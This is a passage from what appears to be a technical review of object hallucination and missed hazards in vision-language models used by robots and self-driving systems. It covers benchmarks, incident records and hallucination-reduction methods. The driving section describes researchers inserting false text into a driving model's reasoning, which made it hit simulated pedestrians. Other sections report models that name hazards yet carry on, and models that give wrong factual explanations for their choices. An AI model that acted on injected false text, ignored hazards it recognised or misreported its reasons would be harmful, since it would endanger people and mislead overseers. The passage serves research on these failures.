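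Models get no benefit from that bias when a pair of matching videos counts only if they get both right. By this measure, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%, which is less than the 11% (one pair in nine) expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision were the only models above 33%. All three have newer successors, which may do better.

Showing the models more frames did not reliably help. A confidence threshold might not help either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model whose internal signals the researchers examined, gave wrong answers of "the same" with higher confidence than correct answers about a change. If a robot using such a model spilled half the water on the way to the cup, it might report that all of it had arrived. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the weakness affects robot manipulation.

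### What pouring robots measure and assume

Current pouring systems can avoid judging quantity by eye. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowVLA*, combine π0.5 with a force sensor in the robot's wrist. Their system, described in October 2026, estimates the mass it has poured from the forces on the wrist, the positions of the joints and the camera images. It begins to tilt the pot back when

$$\hat{M} + \hat{T} \ge g$$

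where $\hat{M}$ is the estimated mass already poured, $\hat{T}$ is the mass that will still flow out while the pot returns upright, and $g$ is the amount the user requested. With a target of 300 g and 5 g still to come, the robot starts to tilt back at 295 g.

In 123 attempts to pour 100, 200 or 300 g of water from a coffee pot, FlowVLA completed the task 64.2% of the time. In 53.7% of the attempts, it also finished within 10% of the requested amount. The rates for π0.5 alone were 21.7% and 2.9%. Excessive spillage counted as a failure, but the researchers don't report a separate rate for it. FlowVLA failed to grasp the pot in 39 attempts and failed at a later stage in five, so spills caused at most five of its failures with the coffee pot. With a soy-sauce dispenser, it completed 11 of 31 attempts, and the researchers attribute the failures to difficult grasps and spills from the spout.

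The trials fixed in advance most of what a robot would have to check at home. A receiving container was always in place, on a scale that recorded the result. The instruction named the type of container and liquid, and the researchers trained a separate model for each combination. No trial used a cup that was lidded, upside down or already full.

The force sensor could help with some of these cases. If the pot ran dry, the flow would stop, and the system's rule is to try once more and then return the pot upright. But the sensor responds to liquid leaving the pot, wherever the liquid lands. In training, the water that left the pot normally ended up in the receiver. If the cup were missing, FlowVLA would probably pour 200 g of water onto the table and register a successful pour. The camera images might reveal the mistake, but the researchers did not test this.

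*T-Rex* (2025) has a stricter standard for spills and counts a trial as a failure if a single drop lands on the table. It also tests whether the robot can tell a full cup from an empty one of the same model in a different colour, but both cups are always present.

Gajdošech and colleagues come closest to linking an object error to a failed pour on a real robot. Their robot tended a bar with six different glasses. In each of 35 rounds, a person ordered wine, then a beer, then another beer. GPT-4o mini chose the glass, the specialised detector located it, and the arm poured plastic particles from an open bottle kept in a fixed place. The language model used its memory of earlier orders to avoid filling a glass twice.

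Of the 105 pours, 81% succeeded. About five failed because of detector errors, such as missing the beer glass. Another five or so spilled a few particles, and in about eleven the language model needed correction, for instance when it suggested the wrong glass for a drink. The researchers counted detector errors separately from spills, so they showed on a real robot that a missed object can ruin an order, but not that one caused a spill.

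None of these trials shows a real robot spilling liquid because a model invented a cup or misjudged its state. The robots did spill, but the causes the researchers give are mechanical, such as the spout of the soy-sauce dispenser. The evidence that hallucination could cause a spill comes from written plans, question tests and the observation that VLAs often go through a familiar motion when the target is gone. An experimenter could test this directly and safely at the bar by taking away the wine glass, ordering wine and seeing where the plastic particles land.

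### Hazards that nobody mentions

Pouring into the right cup can still be unsafe if the robot has overlooked what stands beside it. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested whether household agents take precautions that their instructions don't mention. In one task, the agent has to pour tea into a mug next to a power strip, and it should move the power strip first.

The benchmark has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 risks. At each step, the agent receives pictures from several cameras, a list of objects it can handle and a record of its earlier actions, then chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening or placing something. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before a dangerous step, such as moving the power strip, and the rest require one afterwards, such as turning off the stove. The software checks for each precaution when it is due, because a plate the robot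 wipes after serving the food looks as clean at the end as one it wiped before.

For the first four columns of figures, the prompt included only a general reminder to consider hazards, while for the last column it listed every precaution.

| Model | Task completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken before a step | Precautions taken after a step | Completed safely with precautions listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
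| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4% | 32.3% | 18.3% | 81.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% | 27.3% | 19.4% | 53.2% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o completed four in five tasks but took only one in six of the precautions needed before a risky step. Precautions needed afterwards, such as turning off the stove, are easier, probably because the agent can infer from the record of its own actions that the stove is still on. To move a power strip out of the way before the risky step, the agent has to notice where the strip is.

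These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be better now. The simulation also leaves out the most serious hazard near a kettle, a person's hand, because nothing in it moves except through the agent's actions. The software checks only whether the power strip is next to the mug when the pour begins. It doesn't simulate tea reaching the strip, so the electric shock is inferred.

### Unseen or ignored

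When the prompt listed the precautions, GPT-4o took 94% of those due before a step and Gemini 2.5 Pro took all of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is perceiving and recognising risks. But a prompt that says to keep electrical appliances away from the water helps both an agent that hasn't seen the power strip and one that has seen it but not thought about it.

Drawing boxes around the objects in the pictures raised the share of risks that models could name before planning by 13.5 points on average, so the models had missed some hazards or misjudged their position. Asking models to list the hazards before they planned gave them no new visual information, yet it raised the share of precautions taken before a step by 19.3 points on average, and from 30.3% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the missed precautions therefore didn't result from poor vision. With this request,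 the agents also completed 9.4% fewer tasks on average, and GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct estimate. The researchers added six kinds of hazard to simulated kitchens, such as a phone lying in a sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. They gave each model two tests on the same scenes. The first tested only whether the model could identify if there was a hazard, and the second tested whether it could choose a next action for the robot that would remove the hazard. They ran both tests with the camera image alone and again with a correct written description of the visible objects and their states.

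With the description, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of the hazards and acted on 60.1%. In 65.2% of cases, the two tests agreed, meaning that it did both or neither. If $a$ is the percentage of hazards it named without acting and $b$ the percentage it acted on without naming, then

$$a - b = 92.5 - 60.1 = 32.4 \qquad a + b = 100 - 65.2 = 34.8 \qquad a = 33.6$$

The same calculation for two other models gives this breakdown, with figures rounded:

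| Model | Acted on from the image alone | Added by the description | Named but not acted on | Neither named nor acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 27% | 34% | 6% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 | 20% | 25% | 35% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10% | 9% | 41% | 39% |

The second column of figures is roughly the share of hazards that the model missed because it couldn't see them well enough. The third is the share that it could name when asked but carried on with the task anyway. The two shares are similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Poor vision explains few of Qwen3-VL-32B's failures. In the other cases, it either carried on despite being able to name the hazard or didn't identify it as a hazard even when given the facts in writing.

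These shares are approximate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on only 100 examples because of the cost. A written description can draw attention to a hazard, which would make poor vision look more important than it is. But a model got no credit for planning to deal with the hazard a step later, which would make ignoring hazards look more common than it is.

The phone in the sink belongs to the category closest to a spill, objects that water would damage. From the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 21% of these hazards and removed 7%. With the description, it named 86% but removed only 36%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 14 cases, but the model clearly fails at two stages, noticing the hazard and removing it. With better vision, it would notice most of these hazards, but in more than half of the cases it would still turn on the tap without removing them.

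Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suspect that working on the task distracts the model from the hazard. To test this, they had a second copy of each open model look for hazards and pass its findings to the planner. Qwen3-VL-32B then handled 71.1% of the appliance hazards, such as metal in a microwave, up from 0.7%. Its overall rate rose only from 19.7% to 32.5%, because it did worse on fires and unsanitary objects.

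A separate hazard spotter can also invent hazards. In kitchens without an added hazard, nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half of the time. A robot that stopped for each report would rarely finish washing the knife, and its owner might soon turn off the warnings.

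## Navigation tests and reports from robots in use

A robot moving through a building sees only a small part of it at a time. An object missing from the current image may be behind a door or around a corner, so the robot has to search before it can report that the object is absent. The report's reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch a plate from the kitchen. Let $\pi$ be the chance, before the search, that the plate is there, $c$ the share of its possible places that the robot has looked at, and $d$ the probability that the robot recognises a plate in view. If the robot has seen no plate, Bayes' rule gives

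$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{not seen}) = \frac{\pi(1-cd)}{1-\pi cd}$$

With $\pi$ at 50% and $d$ at 90%, the plate still has a 35% chance of being in the kitchen after the robot has searched half of the room without finding it. A complete search lowers the chance to 9%, which is the remaining risk that the robot looked straight at the plate and missed it.

Searching longer also gives the robot more chances to detect a plate that isn't there. At the 2% error rate of the earlier example, a robot that takes 20 independent views of a kitchen without a plate has a 33% chance of at least one false sighting. A robot that stops searching at the first sighting would then reach for the wrong object or into empty space.

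### Searching a room for an absent object

*VLN-NF*, the April 2026 navigation test that requires agents to explore before giving up, covers both errors. It uses Matterport3D, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings. The researchers took existing instructions to find an object in a particular room and had a language model replace each object with a plausible one that the room lacked. They then ran an object detector on every view of the room and kept only the replacements it never found. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%.

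Each false instruction has a true counterpart with the same starting point and room. The agent moves between viewpoints and finishes by either identifying the target or answering NOT-FOUND. The main results come from 718 pairs in ten buildings that the agents had not seen in training.

Counting correct answers alone would reward an agent that guessed from the doorway. The researchers therefore designed a score called REV-SPL (Reach-Explore-Verify SPL, after an older measure of path efficiency). It is the average of this product over all runs:

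$$R \times D \times C \times \min\!\left(\frac{p}{\ell},\ \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

$R$ is 1 if the agent enters the right room and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the share of the room's labelled objects that came into view. The last factor compares the length of the agent's search, $p$, with that of a reference search, $\ell$. An agent that answers correctly after seeing 80% of the objects scores 0.8 if its search matches the reference length, and 0.4 if its search is half or twice that length.

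In the table below, DUET is a navigation model trained on example routes. NavGPT, MapGPT and the Gemini agent rely on general-purpose models. ROAM, the researchers' own method, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct once in the room | REV-SPL |
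|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 5.6% |

Half the instructions are false, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time once it was in the room. None of these agents did much better. The underlying models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

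The very low REV-SPL scores come mostly from the formula's search terms. DUET would have scored 33.8% if only the room and the answer counted. The formula also penalises some sensible behaviour, such as spotting a real plate from the doorway and stopping, because the search is short and coverage is low. The column of correct answers is therefore a better guide to hallucination than REV-SPL.

Agents can fail in two opposite ways, and one is to stop searching too early. Models trained on example routes are particularly at risk because many routes through a room are reasonable and the examples don't mark when a search is complete. DUET saw 69.5% of the objects on average. If we treat that as the share of places it searched, the earlier formula gives a 27% chance that a plate it hasn't seen is in the room.

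The opposite failure is a false find, where the agent reports finding an absent object. ROAM reports success as soon as its detector's confidence passes a fixed threshold in any view, so lowering the threshold reduces false reports of absence but increases false finds. The test probably understates false finds because the researchers filtered out every absent object that their own detector wrongly detected, and those objects are the most likely to mislead an agent with a similar detector.

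When the GPT-3.5 version of ROAM wrongly reported that a real target was absent, it had usually failed to reach the right room (55.7% of these errors). For example, a robot might report no plate in the kitchen after searching the pantry. Uncertain recognition accounted for 31.0% of the errors, and poor control of the search for 13.3%.

Agents can also keep widening their search when an expected landmark doesn't appear. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes this "runaway search" in 4 of 18 failed runs. One agent followed a red carpet through six rooms and stopped at a fire extinguisher 34 metres from the right one. Another never clearly saw the picture it was looking for in 57 views and stopped at an unreadable plaque. The targets existed in these runs, so the agents needed to reconsider an earlier turn rather than report that the target was absent.

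In a related failure, the path looked free, but an agent stayed stuck at the threshold of an open door from step 55 to step 192. The software reported every forward move as carried out, although the picture stopped changing. The researchers blame the scanned geometry and the interface, since the agent had chosen the correct route, but the agent also had more than a hundred steps to notice that it was not moving.

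### Checking a building during an alarm

Search matters more when a model must check whether a building is empty. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 11 VLMs explore simulated buildings during an evacuation alarm. Each model had to check that nobody was left inside and then choose the safest room for people to gather in. The 16 buildings were homes, offices, clinics and schools with four to six rooms each. They contained furniture and other static objects but no people, so the test doesn't show how often a model would overlook a person.

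The navigation test shows how often a model skips a room where a person might be. The eight open models left at least one room unvisited in about 95% of runs. The three closed models explored more, but how much more depended on the type of memory they were given. In one version, software kept a map of rooms and objects that the model could edit. In the other, the model had to produce the map itself from the full history of pictures and its own replies.

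| Model | Map kept by | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Seen objects on final map | Correct map entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Software | 98% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Model | 100% | 81% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Software | 74% | 57% | 77% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Model | 95% | 78% | 43% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Software | 70% | 59% | 64% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Model | 93% | 76% | 59% | 85% |
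| Qwen3-VL 235B | Software | 51% | 38% | 59% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Model | 63% | 47% | 28% | 74% |

Incorrect entries include invented objects, duplicates, and real objects placed in the wrong room. Invented objects therefore made up at most 10% of Gemini's entries and at most 32% of GPT-6 Sol's when software kept the map.

An external map helped the models retain what they had seen, but it made two of them stop too soon. With the software's map, Claude and GPT-6 Sol ended 74% of runs with rooms unvisited and steps remaining. Without it, Claude did so in 21% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 10%. Claude saw many more objects without the map, but it correctly recorded only 55% of them at any point and later lost about a quarter of those. Models forgot more in larger buildings. To limit costs, the researchers turned reasoning off for Claude and GPT-6 Sol and set it low for Gemini, so these models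 may do better with normal settings.

Darkness and smoke caused different failures. The simulator counts an object as seen if it covers at least 200 pixels and, under poor conditions, has enough contrast. At about the brightness of emergency lighting, the closed models still saw most of the objects they normally would, with a drop of 12 percentage points. But the share of seen objects that reached the map fell by 31 points, because the models left many out or recorded them wrongly. Smoke that cut visibility to 2.5 metres hid the objects themselves, and the share the closed models saw fell by 39 points. Errors in the robot's movement and position readings mostly put objects in the wrong place, and Gemini's typical position error grew by 60%.

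### Deciding from a room's name

La Malfa and colleagues tested whether the models chose a gathering place from what they had seen or from what they expected. They repeated the final decision after swapping the chosen room's name in the records with that of a different type of room, leaving the objects, doors and picture unchanged. A model that relied only on its observations would have chosen the same room again, despite its new name. The open models moved to the room that now had the old name in 33% of runs, compared with 9% when the researchers repeated the original prompt. For the closed models, the figures were 22% and 5%. Only Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect.

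When the models had only the names and the layout of the doors, they made their original choice about 60% of the time. When they had the observations but no names, the open models kept their choice in 65% of runs and the closed ones in 73%. So the models used both sources, and could follow the name when it conflicted with the observations. Relying on a name isn't always a mistake, since the model had assigned it after entering the room, but it becomes dangerous when the name is out of date, for instance if someone has since stored gas cylinders in the meeting room.

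The models' explanations were also unreliable. When the models had an external map, between 23% and 40% of their factual claims that software could check were wrong. Gemini, which explored and mapped best, had the highest share of wrong claims. An emergency worker who read its reasons for choosing a room could be misled even if the choice was good.

### Invented and missed obstacles in driving tests

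Driving simulators record stops and collisions, so they come closest to measuring how a hallucinated object affects a robot's motion. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs that write a short description of the scene before they produce a path. Each scene contained one critical object or road feature. The table gives results for a pedestrian in the car's lane at three distances.

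| Model | Mentioned pedestrian: over 20 m, 10–20 m, under 10 m | Invented something: over 20 m, 10–20 m, under 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | 39%, 25%, 100% | 72%, 60%, 50% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 71%, 75%, 83% | 21%, 20%, 19% |
| Alpamayo v1.5 | 76%, 76%, 86% | 19%, 18%, 17% |

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads, so the simulator's images differed from their training data, which probably raised their error rates. ORION was trained in this simulator, so that difference can't explain its errors.

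An invented detail in a driving model's text doesn't necessarily affect the car. ORION's text influences the car's motion, but apparently not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a passage by ORION that had made it brake, and when they shuffled the words, the effect stayed the same. Repeating the single word "depicts" slowed the car almost twice as much.

Alpamayo v1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the researchers inserted a false statement that a car was ahead on an empty road, the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less than normal over 5.9 seconds. In scenes with an obstacle ahead, they inserted text saying that the road was clear and the vehicle should accelerate. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four, but never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time.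 These are the clearest measurements of how a false report can change a vehicle's path, although the researchers wrote the false reports themselves.

The same model also made up obstacles without any prompting. On an empty suburban road, it described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four trials. It finished every time when its text was replaced with an instruction to accelerate. This is consistent with the invented obstacles having stopped the car, but an instruction to accelerate might get a car moving whatever had stopped it. Replacing the text with a neutral, accurate description would have been a better test.

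A model may hit an obstacle even when it has detected it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 in pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from the model's visual signals, yet 58.1% of the paths the model proposed ran into the obstacle. In 24 other scenes, the researchers made the car ahead stop, so the model had to brake. It slowed down but still hit the car in 13 of them. When the car ahead kept driving, there were no collisions.

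The planned distance depended mainly on the vehicle's recent speed. Removing that information changed the plan about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Better object recognition would do little to help a model that already detects the obstacle but hardly reacts to it. The study recorded collisions, whereas the unmodified model always stopped in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The closed-loop tests used different simulators, which may explain some of the difference.

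In other driving tests, models' decisions were also only loosely connected to the objects in the scene. When researchers removed an object in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), the models consistently stopped mentioning it, but their new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in their new text. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that masking an irrelevant object changed VLMs' driving decisions about as often as masking a relevant one.

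Missed obstacles cause some collisions in simulation. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) used CLIP, the image-text model inside LLaVA, to warn a simulated vehicle of danger. CLIP underestimated the danger from partly hidden barriers. The researchers link this error to about 5% of the remaining collisions on one racing task, and it was the main cause of failure on a harder driving map.

A driving model can have a low collision rate and still stop when there is no hazard. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), extra training raised the collision-free rate of the AutoVLA model from 55.9% to 74.0%, but its rate of unnecessary braking in matched scenes without the hazard also rose, to 12.8%. Another model, LAW, had a perfect collision-free rate before the extra training because it barely moved.

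### Incidents involving robots in use

There seems to be no public record of an injury, collision or damage caused by a VLM inventing or missing an object. Robots in use have missed obstacles, but the available accounts either describe other kinds of perception software or don't identify the component that failed.

The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton groups 18 of them under robots, vehicles and other physical systems. None of those 18 incidents' titles names a VLM as the cause. Atherton warns that the numbers partly reflect which events the editors chose to research, so they can't serve as accident rates.

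One of the 18 is a clear case of a missed obstacle. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026), the company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass. The entry lists object detection and sensor fusion among the systems involved, but no VLM. The crash resembles older failures such as the 2018 Uber test car crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, years before companies put VLMs into cars. Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco Robotics robot hit another Chicago bus shelter. The AI Incident Database (2026) notes only that Coco was investigating the cause.

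Labels in such databases can mislead anyone who counts cases. In January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stalled on the tracks. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to the AI Incident Database (2026). The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) lists object detection among the system's tasks, so a search for that label would return this incident even though the robot's perception may have worked properly.

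### Robotaxis that include a VLM

Waymo's driverless taxis are a more relevant case because their design includes a VLM. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that send information to the software that generates the car's path. One combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar for fast reactions. The other is a VLM for unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around.

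Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes VLMs as too slow for real-time control and lacking in spatial awareness, so the company uses its VLM for "hints" and doesn't rely on it to locate obstacles. The car could therefore take a needless detour if the VLM reports a fire that isn't there, or stay on a dangerous route that its other sensors show as clear if the VLM misses a real one. Neither post reports how often the hints are wrong.

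The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether a software recall stopped these taxis from passing school buses that had halted with their lights flashing, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported events happened after Waymo had deployed its fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. A taxi might pass a bus because it missed the extended stop arm, or because it detected the arm and chose the wrong action, as Alpamayo did with obstacles. The description of the query doesn't attribute the events to the VLM or to either kind of error.

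Such models have a more direct role in other cars. Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that the Chinese carmaker XPeng is extending its second-generation VLA to another type of onboard chip. As more vehicles run VLAs, the lack of documented cases will become more informative if companies investigate and publish their failures.

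Published robot research often lacks clear records of safety problems. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reviewed papers on nine groups of methods and could not identify counts of safety events, human interventions and recoveries for seven of the groups. If a person stops a robot's arm before it reaches the wrong object and nobody records the intervention, the trial leaves no evidence of the error.

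Even a detailed log may not show what caused an incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which can include robots, to investigate and report serious incidents once the relevant rules apply. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) points out that most tools for examining a model's internal signals show what tends to cause an error across many cases, whereas an investigator has to explain a single incident. A robot's early mistake also changes what its camera captures next, so it may cause later errors. The researchers propose replaying the incident in a simulator that gives the same result every time, then changing one internal signal to see whether the accident still happens. For a crash into a glass shelter, the simulator would have to reproduce the reflections that the robot's cameras captured.

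## Trials of methods that reduce hallucination in the model

Developers can try to reduce hallucination by changing how a VLM picks each word, training it on better answers, or checking its text afterwards. Nearly all trials of these methods used photographs. Many trials reported fabrication more prominently than omission, so a method could look successful even when the model overlooked more objects.

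### Subtracting what the model expects

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) changes how the model picks words. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that a model with a poor view falls back on its expectations. When they added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model gave "black" less probability and favoured "yellow" and "green". VCD runs the model on both the original picture $v$ and a noisy copy $v'$, then subtracts part of the second result from the first:

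$$\text{score}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(w \mid v) - \alpha\,\ell(w \mid v')$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit, the model's raw score for a word $w$ before conversion to a probability. The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1.

Suppose the model has written "Next to the stove is a" and the picture shows a pan but no kettle.

| Word | Logit, clear picture | Logit, noisy picture | VCD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pan | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
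| kettle | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.0 |

If these are the only two candidates, the subtraction changes the more probable word from "kettle", at 62%, to "pan", also at 62%. The noise lowered the score of "pan" by 1.5 points and that of "kettle" by 0.5, as expected if "pan" came from the picture and "kettle" from a language prior.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that VCD helps the true word only if the noise lowers its logit by more than it lowers the false word's. Suppose the model mistook a steel jug for a kettle. If noise that hid the jug lowered the logit of "kettle" by 1.5 and that of "pan" by 0.5, VCD would raise the probability of "kettle" from 62% to 82%. VCD can therefore correct errors caused by a language prior but may reinforce errors that start in the vision encoder.

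Chen and colleagues tested how often the subtraction helps by giving LLaVA-1.5-7B multiple-choice questions about the objects in 2,000 photographs. VCD favoured the true object in only 41.6% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%, or to 63.3% with $\alpha$ at 3. A related method, AvisC, alters the image features inside the model instead of the picture. It favoured the true object in 98.3% of the questions and raised accuracy to 83.1%. In a yes-or-no test, AvisC also raised the share of present objects that the model found from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered its false-yes rate from 8.1% to 7.0%.

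### Why VCD looked better at first

In the original trial, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial POPE from 79.0% to 80.9%. Recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%. These figures imply that the share of questions about absent objects to which the model wrongly answered yes rose from about 15% to 22%. With InstructBLIP, VCD lowered this share from about 27% to 20% and hardly changed recall.

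Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute most of VCD's success on POPE to two side effects. The first is that VCD shifts answers towards "yes", which raises accuracy when a model answers "no" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's accuracy on POPE's random split from 86.7% to 90.2%, while VCD raised it to 89.2%.

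The second comes from a cutoff that VCD uses to exclude implausible words. In Leng and colleagues' settings, it discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. If "no" has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, the cutoff removes "yes", which sampling by probability would otherwise choose about once in eleven tries. Always taking the most probable word prevents the same mistake without VCD. When Yin and colleagues used that rule as the baseline, adding VCD raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%. It also lowered the score on the perception part of MME, a broader test of ability, from 1,475 to 1,390.

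### Redirecting scattered attention

A newer approach adjusts where the model looks. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, observed that LLaVA's attention tends to concentrate on one kind of thing when it names a real object, and to spread over unrelated regions when it invents one. Their method uses a separate model to divide the picture into $n$ categories, such as sofa, dog and floor. For each attention head, software adds up the share of attention $p_c$ that falls on each category and computes

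$$E = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

$E$ is 0 when all the attention is on one category and 1 when it is spread evenly. With four categories, a head with 97% of its attention on the sofa and 1% on each of the others has an $E$ of 0.12. The software then boosts the regions that the heads as a group respond to most strongly, boosting them more in heads with a high $E$.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 47.9% to 24.2%, and average POPE accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.8%. But the captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects, with recall falling from 78.1% to 68.2%, and generating text took up to 20% longer.

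### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question about a picture, one better than the other. For *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected the wrong segments of a model's answers. The corrected answer served as the better one and the original as the worse, so the two differed only where the model had made an error. With 200 such examples, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many rankings of whole answers. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the expense of correcting segments by hand makes the method hard to extend to large image collections, so later methods automate the feedback.

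Many of these methods use an objective called direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against those of a frozen copy of the original model, to limit how far the model drifts. If the preferred caption is "a stove with a pan" and the rejected one is "a stove with a pan and a kettle", the model can satisfy the objective by learning to recognise that there is no kettle, or by learning to end its captions earlier.

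In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from the second route. The table shows the results for four publicly available versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 photographs.

| Model | Source of the preferences | Absent objects among all mentions | Recall | Kinds of object named per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | None | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 |
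| RLAIF-V | Feedback from open AI models | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | The caption's CHAIR score | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 |
| CSR | The model's own scores, adjusted with CLIP | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | Hallucinations inserted into the rejected answers | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 |

Lee made the original LLaVA stop earlier by raising the score it gives, at each step, to the marker that ends the text, until its recall matched that of each trained model. Stopping earlier alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in hallucination for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR across two sets of photographs. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage over early stopping. RLAIF-V had the largest advantage, with 4 to 5 percentage points less hallucination at equal recall, so its training did more than make the model stop sooner.

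Comparing caption lengths would not have revealed this effect, because RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but repeated objects instead of naming new ones. When Lee made the first three trained models write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall. The original LLaVA still named about half of the kinds of object that the trained models missed. Adding the extra objects it was most confident about to the trained models' captions brought recall back to within a point of the original. Invented objects then made up a smaller share of the distinct objects named than in the original captions, by 5.2 points for RLAIF-V and by 1.1 to 1.9 points for the other two. This method requires a second caption from a second model.

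A different reward can make a model say more. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, using software to score the descriptions it wrote. When a whole description shared one score, a single invented object also counted against the correct statements around it, and the model learned to make fewer claims. The researchers' method, SCAPO, scores each part of a sentence separately. It penalises a part that contains an invented object or no object, and rewards a part that names real objects, especially new ones. To assign these rewards, the researchers labelled 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 training photographs.

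With SCAPO, the share of real objects that the model mentioned in COCO pictures rose from 64.3% to 73.7%, while its hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 13.4%. On AMBER, another image test, that share rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, and the hallucination rate barely moved (4.9% to 4.8%). SCAPO's main benefit was therefore fewer omissions. Ordinary DPO on the same model slightly improved the combined caption score on AMBER but reduced accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 83.9% to 71.8%.

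### Training with object locations

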